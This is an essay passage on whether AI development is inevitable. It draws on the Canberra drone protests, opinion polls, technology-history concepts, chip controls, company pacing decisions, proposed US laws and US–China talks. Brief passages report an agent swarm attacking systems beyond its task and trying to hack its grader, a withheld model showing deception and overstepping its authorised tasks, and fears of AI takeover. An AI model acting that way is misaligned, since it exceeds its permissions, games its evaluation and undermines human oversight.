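In real campaigns, people have to decide whether to act, so campaigns provide evidence that questionnaires can't. One of the best documented is a dispute over delivery drones in Canberra, Australia. *Resisting technological inevitability* (Zenz and Powles, 2024) reconstructs it partly from 1,119 pages of government documents that residents obtained under freedom of information law.

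The drones belonged to Wing, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In July 2018 Wing began its first trial in a residential suburb, Bonython, which had about 4,000 residents. The drones mostly delivered coffee, other drinks and snacks. Only 164 "testers", about 4% of residents, could order from Wing, but everyone else had to listen to the drones too.

Zenz and Powles find three narratives in what Wing and the local government said about drones:

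- **Necessity:** cities need drones to reduce traffic and emissions, and those that refuse them will fall behind.
- **Desire:** drones bring economic growth and a reputation for innovation.
- **Presumption:** drones are already here, so people need only decide how to manage them.

Zenz and Powles treat all three as claims of inevitability, although they acknowledge that nobody said outright that drones were inevitable. Only the presumption narrative clearly fits that description. Wing wrote that the question was "not if drones will be a part of our future" but how to manage it. Promises of growth and less traffic are ordinary sales talk that a company might use for a product nobody considers inevitable.

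The government of the Australian Capital Territory, which runs Canberra, was cautious about drone deliveries at first. In January 2018 one of its departments listed 15 risks, including noise, loss of privacy and harm to wildlife, and noted which ones the territory could deal with alone. In February the government was planning a "comprehensive regulatory framework", but by August it planned a "light touch" law. A year after planning comprehensive rules, it told an inquiry that it had no legal power to regulate drone deliveries comprehensively, and described its role as licensing land to Wing.

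The government also relied on Wing for evidence. It used the company's own noise measurements to conclude that the drones met local standards. It cited wildlife research that Wing had commissioned, but left out that the government's own ecologists had found this research an insufficient basis for the trial. Agencies sometimes passed residents' complaints back and forth. One resident waited six weeks for the federal aviation regulator to reply that it didn't deal with noise and was referring the complaint back to the territory.

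Zenz and Powles believe that the government retreated because officials had accepted narratives of inevitability. The documents also fit a simpler explanation, that officials wanted investment and a reputation for welcoming new technology. A government with those aims may be lenient with a company even if officials think drones could fail. Officials and companies talked alike, as they did in the Senate hearings on AI, but that doesn't show that the talk changed anyone's mind.

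The residents kept resisting. Within a month of the first deliveries, they had formed a group called Bonython Against Drones, whose committee included a retired expert in aviation law and a former public servant. Volunteers went door to door and found that 80% of the people they spoke to opposed the trial. Wing told the inquiry that only 40% of the feedback it received was negative. Neither figure is reliable, because people may tell a campaigner what she wants to hear, and Wing counted only those who contacted it. A petition to end the trial had the support of 1,043 residents, and the group's lobbying led the territory's parliament to open the inquiry in November 2018.

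The group also refused to limit the discussion to how the drones should operate. The inquiry's chair asked the group's convenor, Nev Sheather, whether residents would support quieter drones if there were also privacy laws and assurances about safety. Sheather said no, because Wing planned so many more flights that they would cancel out any reduction in noise.

Residents called the trial a "fait accompli" and a "done-deal experiment", yet they still fought it. They evidently thought that officials had made up their minds but that the decision could still change. The experiments by Laurin and colleagues suggest another reason they resisted. The government kept calling the service a trial, and a trial can end, so residents had grounds to see it as unsettled. The noise also made the service impossible to ignore. One resident did write that drones were "the inevitable", but even that person sent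 a submission to the inquiry.

### Did the residents drive Wing out?

Wing left Canberra in 2023, but the campaign may not have been the main reason. The Bonython trial ended in February 2019, a few weeks before its licence was due to expire. In April, during the inquiry, Wing opened a commercial service in Gungahlin, in the north of the city. The inquiry reported in July and recommended little more than better public information, talks with federal agencies and an independent study of wildlife. That study had still not appeared when Zenz and Powles wrote.

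Wing then flew over Gungahlin for more than four years. In August 2023 it said it was leaving because it now operated from large shopping centres instead of its own warehouses, and hadn't found a suitable centre in Canberra. That explanation fits what Wing was doing elsewhere, though a company has an obvious motive to prefer it to admitting defeat. Wing had launched in Logan, in Queensland, in 2019, and more than half of its 100,000 deliveries worldwide in 2021 were there. It added the Gold Coast in October 2022 and Ipswich in April 2023.

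Continued opposition could have made Canberra less attractive than Queensland. But Zenz and Powles cite no document in which Wing gives this as a reason for leaving, and four years is a long time for a company to stay after its opponents have defeated it.

The campaign had a clearer effect on national policy than on Wing's departure. A few residents of one suburb made a detailed legal case that the federal infrastructure department had been wrong to treat drones as exempt from aircraft noise regulations. In response, the department changed its position and reviewed the rules, which apply across the country. The campaign may also have led Wing to end the Bonython trial early, although Wing never said so.

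Zenz and Powles say that the residents' resistance "falsifies the logic of inevitability". It does refute the idea that people must adapt to whatever a company flies over their homes, but not the prediction that drone deliveries will spread, because deliveries grew in Queensland while Canberra was getting rid of them.

Logan is a useful comparison because its residents heard much the same promises as Bonython's but did not organise. If such promises were enough to silence people, Bonython should have been quiet too. Zenz and Powles credit the difference largely to the skills and persistence of a few people in Bonython, and partly to Canberra's tradition of community councils. They warn that silence in Logan does not mean residents approved. Nor does it show that they felt resigned, since they may simply have minded the drones less.

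### Americans are not warming to AI

Opinion polls can show whether people dislike AI and whether they want the government to regulate it. They are less useful for finding out whether people think they can affect AI.

Dislike of AI has grown over the past year. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults in March and found that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. Among adults under 30, it was 47%. Gallup's overall figure had been 40% in 2023, though, so opinion had improved before it worsened again.

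If people rationalised AI as it became part of their lives, growing use should make them like it more. Laurin's studies may not apply here, because AI has spread gradually, without a single starting date such as an inauguration. Worries about jobs could also have outweighed any tendency to accept it. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years.

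Most Americans want more regulation of AI, though how many depends on the wording of the question. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% of 1,330 adult citizens said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. Quinnipiac found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough. The gap may be partly because Annenberg's respondents could also answer "about the right amount" or "too much", while Quinnipiac reported only whether people thought the government was doing enough. Similarly, 49% of Annenberg's respondents opposed a new data centre in their area and 30% were neutral, while 65% of Quinnipiac's opposed one in their community.

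People can want regulation without disliking AI. Among the few who told Annenberg that AI's effect on the country would be "very positive", 43% still said the government had done too little.

Quinnipiac also asked whether AI development was "moving faster than you expected", and 51% said it was. The question measures surprise rather than a wish to slow down, since an enthusiast could give the same answer as someone who was frightened.

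None of these three polls includes results on whether people think that they, or citizens in general, can influence AI. Someone who wants strict rules but is sure they will never come would be counted simply as a supporter of regulation, though this is the state of mind that critics of inevitability worry about.

The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, came closer to measuring this. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. People read one of several short messages about AI, or none, and then answered questions. Some questions measured collective efficacy, or belief in what people can achieve together, by asking how much respondents agreed with statements such as "I am optimistic that we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI". Others asked whether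 they trusted the government or companies to do it.

None of the messages said that AI was inevitable. Some came close to saying the opposite. One, for example, described a system "rigged" by the wealthy and added that "it doesn't have to be this way". Two others described the people who choose an AI's data, program it and check its results. Readers of these two messages agreed with the idea that AI doesn't need humans about 4% and 6% less than the control group did, so a short message can make AI seem less independent of people. The graphs FrameWorks published to support its advice don't include results for collective efficacy, so they don't show whether the messages made people feel any more able to influence AI.

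### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied whether people hear that AI is inevitable and then measured what they do. One would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show people a real bill, such as one requiring safety tests for powerful models, along with a short account of AI's benefits and dangers. Everyone would read the same text except for a statement about AGI's future, which would depend on the group to which researchers had randomly assigned them:

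- no statement
- AGI is certain, whatever anyone does
- AGI is 90% likely
- whether AGI arrives depends on laws and other choices
- AGI is certain, followed by a note that companies benefit when people believe this

The note would test whether people can protect themselves against the message. *Rationalization*, from Laurin's MAGIC Lab, says people find it harder to rationalise something when they can catch themselves doing it. The 90% group would show whether a small doubt makes people resist AI as it made them resist the speed limit.

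Afterwards, researchers would ask people how much they liked the prospect of AGI, whether they supported the bill, and whether they thought people like them could affect what happens. They would also offer everyone a chance to write to their representative. Whether people write matters most, because the critics' fear is about what people do. The combination of results would show how the claim of certainty worked, if it worked at all:

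| Effect of hearing that AGI is certain | Liking for AGI | Belief in one's influence | Letters supporting the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rationalise it | Rises | Little change | Fewer |
| People give up | Little change | Falls | Fewer |
| People push back | Falls | Little change | More |

The experiment would have to be much larger than the ones by Laurin and colleagues. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

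n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in two groups who write in support of the bill. If 20% write after reading no statement and 15% write after reading that AGI is certain, each group needs about 900 people, or 4,500 across all five groups. If the share falls only to 18%, each group needs about 6,000. A drop of two percentage points would still matter politically if it applied to a whole country.

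A single message might also have less effect than years of hearing it, and most people in the comparison group would already have heard that AGI is coming. Researchers could partly address this by repeating the messages over several weeks and contacting participants again a few months later. They should also recruit local councillors and legislators' staff, since in Canberra it was the government that backed down.

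## Where does pressure change the course of AI, and where is it absorbed?

When Wing's drones left Canberra, the company was already flying more of them in Queensland. People who try to change the course of AI face the same problem on a larger scale, because if the public stops one maker, another may do the same work. Social constructivists are right that people make technologies, but markets, rival states and existing equipment absorb a good deal of pressure, so people with limited time and money have to choose where to push. In 2025 and 2026, pressure changed what AI companies said and, to a small extent, what they did. Binding laws and an agreement between the United States and China would probably change the most, but they are still mostly proposals.

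### The weight of a large system

Technological momentum is a technical system's growing resistance to change as money, skills and institutions gather around it. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea while studying electric power. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that his systems included banks and factories as well as power companies. Such a system has mass (its machines, companies and trained people), speed (its rate of growth) and direction (its goals). *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's idea, says that technology is not fate but that people "are clearly not free to make whatever they please".

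In *Technological momentum*, Hughes (1994) placed the concept between constructivism and determinism. Society can shape a young system fairly easily, but as the system matures, it does more to shape society. Constructivists are therefore most useful for understanding a technology's early years, and determinists for the later ones.

Hughes noticed how momentum works inside a company while writing a biography of the American inventor Elmer Sperry. Hughes (1991) recalls in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to abandon products in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital, so he often had to set up a new company as well as invent the device.

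But politics can also shape a system for a long time. In the early twentieth century, Chicago had a single electricity system with a few large power stations. London had 65 electrical utilities, 49 types of supply and 10 different frequencies, so a Londoner might use different kinds of electricity for toast and light. British engineers were as good as American ones. The difference came from laws, passed from 1882 onwards, that kept electricity companies within local government boundaries, some of them medieval. Hughes uses the case to argue against determinism, and I think it supports him well, though this political choice also made electricity expensive for Londoners.

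AI already has a lot of momentum. Companies have built data centres, signed contracts for power and trained engineers to work on large language models. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it now has many more owners who want it to grow. But AI is easier to redirect than electricity in one respect, because AI chips are outdated within several years, while a power station can run for forty. Companies have to keep buying new chips, and each purchase gives governments another chance to set conditions.

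### Too early to know, too late to change

Hughes's account seems to recommend acting early. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why that is difficult. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought their worst problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

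In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the early half of this dilemma to explain why he supports slowing AI now but did not in 2023. He says nobody would have known what to do with the extra time then. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

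That is a reasonable account of what researchers could have learned, but it leaves out how much harder it has become to slow AI down. Researchers would have learned less from a slowdown in 2023, but it would have been easier to arrange because fewer people used AI and Anthropic had no public shareholders.

Knowledge also tends to come from accidents. Amodei says that two things changed his mind. One was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. The other thing that changed his mind was how much AI had begun to speed up AI research.

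Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can later correct, and keeping other options available in case the chosen one goes wrong. This works only if people still have control when they discover the mistake. Forethought cites a definition of lock-in as a moment after which far fewer outcomes remain likely. People find out about the harm from most technologies some time before that moment, but if an AI escaped control, they might not find out until that moment.

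### Where a small push changes a lot

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small push produces a large change. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote the best-known guide to leverage points, and Nonprofit Quarterly reprints it as *places to intervene in a system* (1997). She ranked numbers such as taxes and standards near the bottom, because changing them seldom changes how the system behaves. Above them are feedback loops, then who has access to information, then the rules and who makes them. The system's goals and the beliefs behind them are at the top.

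Her example of information is a 1986 US law that made factories publish how much toxic pollution they released. The law did not limit pollution or fine anyone for it, yet by 1990 reported emissions had fallen by 40%. For AI, the closest equivalent is a rule requiring companies to let outsiders see what they find when they test their models.

Meadows also thought it was usually better to slow a self-reinforcing loop than to strengthen the forces that check it. AI research now contains such a loop, because each model helps to build the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, used a better one and found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The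 Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Belief in inevitability belongs at the top of Meadows's list of leverage points. Technology and Society quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". A senator who stops believing that AI is unstoppable may reconsider every AI bill.

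In the longer version of her essay, published in 1999, Meadows warned that a system resists change most at its strongest leverage points. It doesn't follow that campaigners should push wherever they meet resistance, because most of the measures that opponents fight could still be weak. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible measures would be powerful, and that opponents fight 9 of those 10. They also fight 36 of the 90 weak ones, perhaps because those are expensive or badly written. Only 9 of the 45 measures they fight are powerful, so resistance raises the chance that a measure is powerful from 10% to just 20%.

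The form of the resistance is more informative. If a company spends heavily to stop a rule from passing, it probably expects the rule to constrain it. If it agrees readily, the rule may require little. If people evade a rule after it takes effect, the rule is already losing force, however strongly they opposed it. Heavy spending against a rule is sometimes a reason to press harder, while evasion is a reason to repair the rule or try something else.

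### What is left after displacement

Displacement is the share of a stopped activity that other people or places take up. A simple formula shows why it matters:

net effect = share of activity stopped × (1 − displacement)

In a hypothetical example, a measure that stops 20% of an activity removes only 4% of it (0.2 × 0.2) if others take up 80% of what was stopped. A measure that stops 80% removes 72% (0.8 × 0.9) if others take up only 10% of what was stopped. The second measure removes 18 times as much, and its lower displacement contributes slightly more to that difference (a factor of 4.5) than the larger amount it stops (a factor of 4).

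The formula treats all activity as equally dangerous. If the people who take up the work are r times as dangerous as those who stopped, the reduction in danger is:

share stopped × (1 − displacement × r)

With 20% stopped, 80% displaced and r = 1.5, this is 0.2 × (1 − 1.2), or −4%, so the measure makes things slightly worse. Employees of safety-minded AI companies rely on this possibility when they argue against withdrawing from the race. But the measure backfires only if displacement is greater than 1/r, or about 67% here, so their argument holds only if displacement is high and rivals are much more reckless.

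Nobody can observe displacement directly, because that would require knowing what rivals would have done otherwise. Displacement also takes time, so the work is delayed even if others eventually take up all of it.

### Chips

Advanced chips look like an excellent place to apply pressure, because few companies can make them and AI developers need them in large numbers. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022. The controls have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been.

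Smuggling has absorbed part of the pressure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The true number is very uncertain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that chips were being diverted. According to PBS News, he told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips.

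Engineers absorb pressure too. Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a part that lags behind and holds back the rest of a system. For instance, when shipbuilders switched to iron hulls and electric motors, magnetic compasses stopped working properly. Navies needed accurate readings to aim their guns, so a lot of money went into the problem, and Sperry and others produced the gyrocompass, which doesn't rely on magnetism. A chip shortage likewise gives Chinese engineers a reason to get more from each chip, and gives Chinese manufacturers a guaranteed market for their own chips.

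The US government has also weakened the controls itself. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is more powerful than the chips Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China before. Nvidia had argued for more sales, so this was a case of ordinary political resistance succeeding.

Congress could tighten the controls again. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names three bills that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. This targets displacement, so it is more promising than adding chips to the forbidden list.

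Chip controls on China do not by themselves slow American companies. Suppose they stop Chinese developers from getting 60% of the chips they would have bought, and that smuggling, Chinese chips and better methods make up for half the loss, leaving a net cut of 30%. If China does a fifth of the world's most advanced AI development, and its work falls in proportion, the world total falls by only 6%. The controls would help slow AI mainly by giving American companies a longer lead, and only if the companies used that lead to slow down.

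### Researchers

Drago thinks there are two ways to steer AI, through the market for AI that assists workers and through scarce talent. Companies have plenty of money, but they can't reliably turn it into better models without a few exceptional researchers.

Those researchers and their colleagues have begun to use their position. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Less than seven weeks later, Amodei published an essay whose title and central proposal used the letter's phrase. He gave other reasons for changing his mind, so he may have taken only the wording from the letter. Still, it is hard to believe a chief executive would ignore so many people in an industry where staff are so hard to replace.

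Signing the letter did not itself stop any work, so its direct effect in the formula was zero. Its indirect effect depended on persuading people who could stop something. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now want their companies to stop training new models entirely. If many of them refused to work on those models, that would be much stronger pressure than a letter.

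People can also exert pressure when they choose an employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it. He says that after a few candidates have done so, other companies nearly always take more interest in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Displacement matters little here, because the candidate wants rivals to do the work more carefully, not to stop it.

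Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but sees a flaw. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may get a false impression of what matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and pushing other companies to do the same, while the standards it sets are still far too low. Amodei says a company can raise its rivals' standards without being in the lead, though less powerfully, and he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The only evidence that the benefit outweighs this drawback is his own account of the company's record.

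AI's growing part in research will make staff either more or less powerful. If AI makes each researcher twice as productive, a company loses twice as much work when one leaves, which gives researchers more power. If AI can do the research without them, it can replace nearly all the work they would have done, and a walkout achieves almost nothing. The evidence from Anthropic so far fits the first possibility better. But the company expects the second to be possible, so staff who are waiting for a better moment to use their influence may not get one.

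### Markets for AI that assists workers

Drago hopes workers threatened with automation will pay for tools that keep them employed, much as fast food helped create a market for weight-loss drugs. He suggests three kinds of product. The first is an AI that belongs to a single person, learns what they know and competes on their behalf. The second is cheap AI that small groups can run on their own computers. The third is AI with superhuman ability in one narrow field, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Drago's own company works on the first, so he has a financial interest as well as useful experience.

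AI products that assist workers exist, but they have not slowed the development of AI that replaces workers. They might not slow it even if they sold well, because a translator can buy an excellent assistant while an agency buys a system that needs no translators. An assistant reduces replacement only if an employer buys it instead of the system that replaces staff. Even then, if 10% of employers who were going to replace their staff equip them instead, but lose half their business to fully automated competitors, replacement falls by only 5%.

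Another difficulty is that a useful personal AI has to record much of what makes its owner hard to replace, and an employer would be eager to have that record. Drago answers that the user alone would control the model. A law could protect that control, but a worker who needs a job may still agree to hand the model over.

Markets are a weak way to stop a technology, but they may make a later law cheaper to comply with. If hospitals can already buy a system that assists doctors and works nearly as well as one that replaces them, a requirement to keep a doctor in charge costs them little.

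### What companies can do on their own

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, though no law required it to do so. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

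OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision slowed AI by a matter of weeks. It may still have fully protected the public from a bad model, if the company fixed the faults. Staff can also keep using a model that customers never see, so a release decision is little evidence of what happens inside the company.

Anthropic delayed an earlier stage of the process by at least six weeks, from November to January. This stage, pretraining, is the first and most expensive part of making a model. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, though Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies "are rarely more than a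 few months apart".

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says he had thought Amodei wanted to slow from 90 km/h to 50, but that 14 days is more like slowing to 85.

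The wait probably delays research by even less than 14 days. The company can keep using its previous model, which takes up some of the work. If the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days sets research back by:

delay = w × (1 − 1/g)

For g = 1.5, a 14-day wait delays progress by less than five days, because 1/1.5, or 67%, of the wait is displaced inside the company. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off, an assumption he considers optimistic. Over six generations, the 14-day waits would delay progress by 28 days in total. If each wait were instead the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the total delay would be 120 to 180 days.

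Under the formula, the more a new model speeds up research, the more of the wait becomes real delay. At g = 5, a 14-day wait delays research by about 11 days. This counts in the rule's favour, because a waiting period slows the self-reinforcing loop most when the loop is strongest, as Meadows would recommend. But when research moves that fast, 14 days may be far too short to find out whether the new model is safe.

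Anthropic's wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one its chief executive recommends for everyone, and the gap is a fair indication of how much competition weakens the pressure to wait. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, which a law requiring them all to wait would prevent. Investors may be less of an obstacle than people assume, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning it announced the delay, though the rise may have had other causes.

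### Laws, and who would benefit from them

Amodei's November essay proposes five elements for a federal law:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess the dangers of their most advanced models.
- **Testing and audits.** Outsiders would check the models and the companies' claims about them.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
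- **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop the next.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government could block the training or release of dangerous models.

He still opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that he asserts the last without arguing for it. The last reason matters a lot because, if nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, going more slowly only postpones the problem unless researchers solve it in the meantime.

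Other companies have moved in the same direction. VandeHei and Allen report that, on the same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies required to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". In late September the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Yet eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

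Part of the resistance comes from the White House. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. In September he had told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). That same month, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. By October, the industry's leaders were becoming a political liability in Washington, according to Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026).

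Sacks has a point that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion, but 10% of the budget of one that spends $100 million. He also objects to a proposal to apply the rules to any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That is about a hundredth of the computing used to train today's leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

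Raising the threshold to 10^27 operations would spare small developers, but it would soon miss dangerous models. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^27 operations today will need only 10^25 in a little over four years. Small models can also be dangerous, as VandeHei and Allen point out, especially those that anyone can download and alter. A better answer to Sacks would be to base the requirements on what a model can do and have the government pay for small companies' evaluators.

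The accusation of regulatory capture doesn't fit every part of the plan. A waiting period would most hold back a company whose new model would greatly speed up its own research, which means Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rather than a start-up that adapts somebody else's model. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obey the rules, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, both of which a company trying to capture its regulator would normally oppose.

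London's experience with electricity is only a limited warning against leaving AI rules to local governments. A power company could not serve the whole city without crossing legally protected boundaries, but an AI developer can sell one model everywhere by following the strictest state's safety rules. Conflicting state laws would be a problem, while merely stricter ones would mostly raise the standard for everyone.

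Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised version of an earlier bill | No binding federal safety standards |
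| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Advanced models need approval before release | Developers can use a model internally before they release it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The 18-month delay is a good example of Collingridge's dilemma. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act this month, most of it would take effect in mid-2028. Amodei forecast that a swarm that could take over much of the internet would arrive between March and September 2027. Agencies need time to hire experts and write rules, but Congress could make the simplest measures, such as a waiting period, take effect immediately.

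The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The libertarian magazine Reason argued that the list of traits would make today's AI illegal. In November, Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would leave most existing products alone, so it would probably meet less resistance from their users. But it would be harder to define, because AI already writes much of the code companies use to build AI.

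A strong law from Congress would stop far more AI development than any company could by itself, because most of the leading developers are American. It is unclear how much of that development would move abroad.

### Talks with China

An agreement between the United States and China would mainly reduce displacement. These figures are invented, but they show how the measures could reinforce one another:

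| Measure | Share of advanced development stopped | Displacement | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law alone | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| US law with well-enforced chip controls | 70% | 30% | 49% |
| US–China agreement with weak checks | 90% | 40% | 54% |
| US–China agreement with strong checks | 90% | 10% | 81% |

The chip controls had little effect by themselves, but they have much more when combined with an American law, because they make it harder for Chinese companies to take up the activity that American companies stop. Adding an agreement with weak checks to this combination makes surprisingly little difference. Strengthening the checks adds 27 percentage points, although it doesn't initially stop any more activity.

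The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. After a state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said AI should remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included that promise.

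So far the talks have produced a useful way to report accidents, but no limits on development. Rivalry on both sides makes limits harder to agree on. Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and Chinese officials may well wonder why they should accept limits from a country that is trying to keep them behind. He could reply that they have more reason to negotiate if they can't expect to win the race. That may be true, but export controls also give them a reason to spend more on their own chips.

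Strong checks are the hardest part of an agreement to slow down AI, and the evaluators Amodei wants to embed in AI companies could provide some of them. He calls these evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic already has some embedded evaluators. But a bank supervisor works for the government that can punish the bank. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would have to believe what evaluators reported from inside the other country's companies, such as Anthropic in San Francisco and DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

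## Could citizens make the choice, and not only companies and governments?

Citizens already decide some things about AI, such as where companies may build data centres. They have much less say over whether anyone builds AGI. Executives and officials control the waiting periods, federal bills and talks with China that might slow its development. When they say "we" can choose, they rarely explain how anyone else would take part.

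### Permission as well as safeguards

Most debate about governing AI concerns safeguards. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, argue that a democracy should first decide whether it wants AGI at all. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in President Biden's White House. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, the people or their representatives should make the decisions that will profoundly change everyone's life.
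2. Building AGI is such a decision, because AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention.
3. AGI is not inevitable, so there is a decision to make.
4. At present, a few people at a few companies are making it.
5. Therefore, it is undemocratic for those companies to pursue AGI without the public's permission.

Premise 1 is too broad. Nobody voted on the car, the contraceptive pill or the smartphone, and a society that held a vote before every disruptive invention would have few inventions. But Lazar and Pascal give a reason to treat AGI differently. A machine that is better than most people at every cognitive task would probably be better at governing, including writing and enforcing rules. People would have good reason to hand it one task after another, and eventually to let it set their priorities. This could happen even if the machine were perfectly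 obedient at every step. Designers could include an off switch, but people are bad at supervising machines that usually work, so they might never use it.

This suggests a narrower principle, that anything likely to take away the public's power to decide later should need the public's approval first. A country that regrets smartphones can still ban them from schools, but it might not be able to reverse a decision to let AGI govern.

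Premise 3 is true only under certain conditions. A democracy can refuse to let its own companies build AGI, but that doesn't bind companies in other countries. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that people can stop a technology, but cloning offers rivals no quick advantage.

Another objection to premise 4 is that Congress could stop the companies and hasn't, so elected representatives have in effect given permission. Lazar and Pascal would call this a choice made "passively, by default". Congress's inaction is weak evidence that the public consents, since most Americans tell pollsters that they want more regulation. But legislators share responsibility for what the companies are doing, because they could forbid it and have left it legal.

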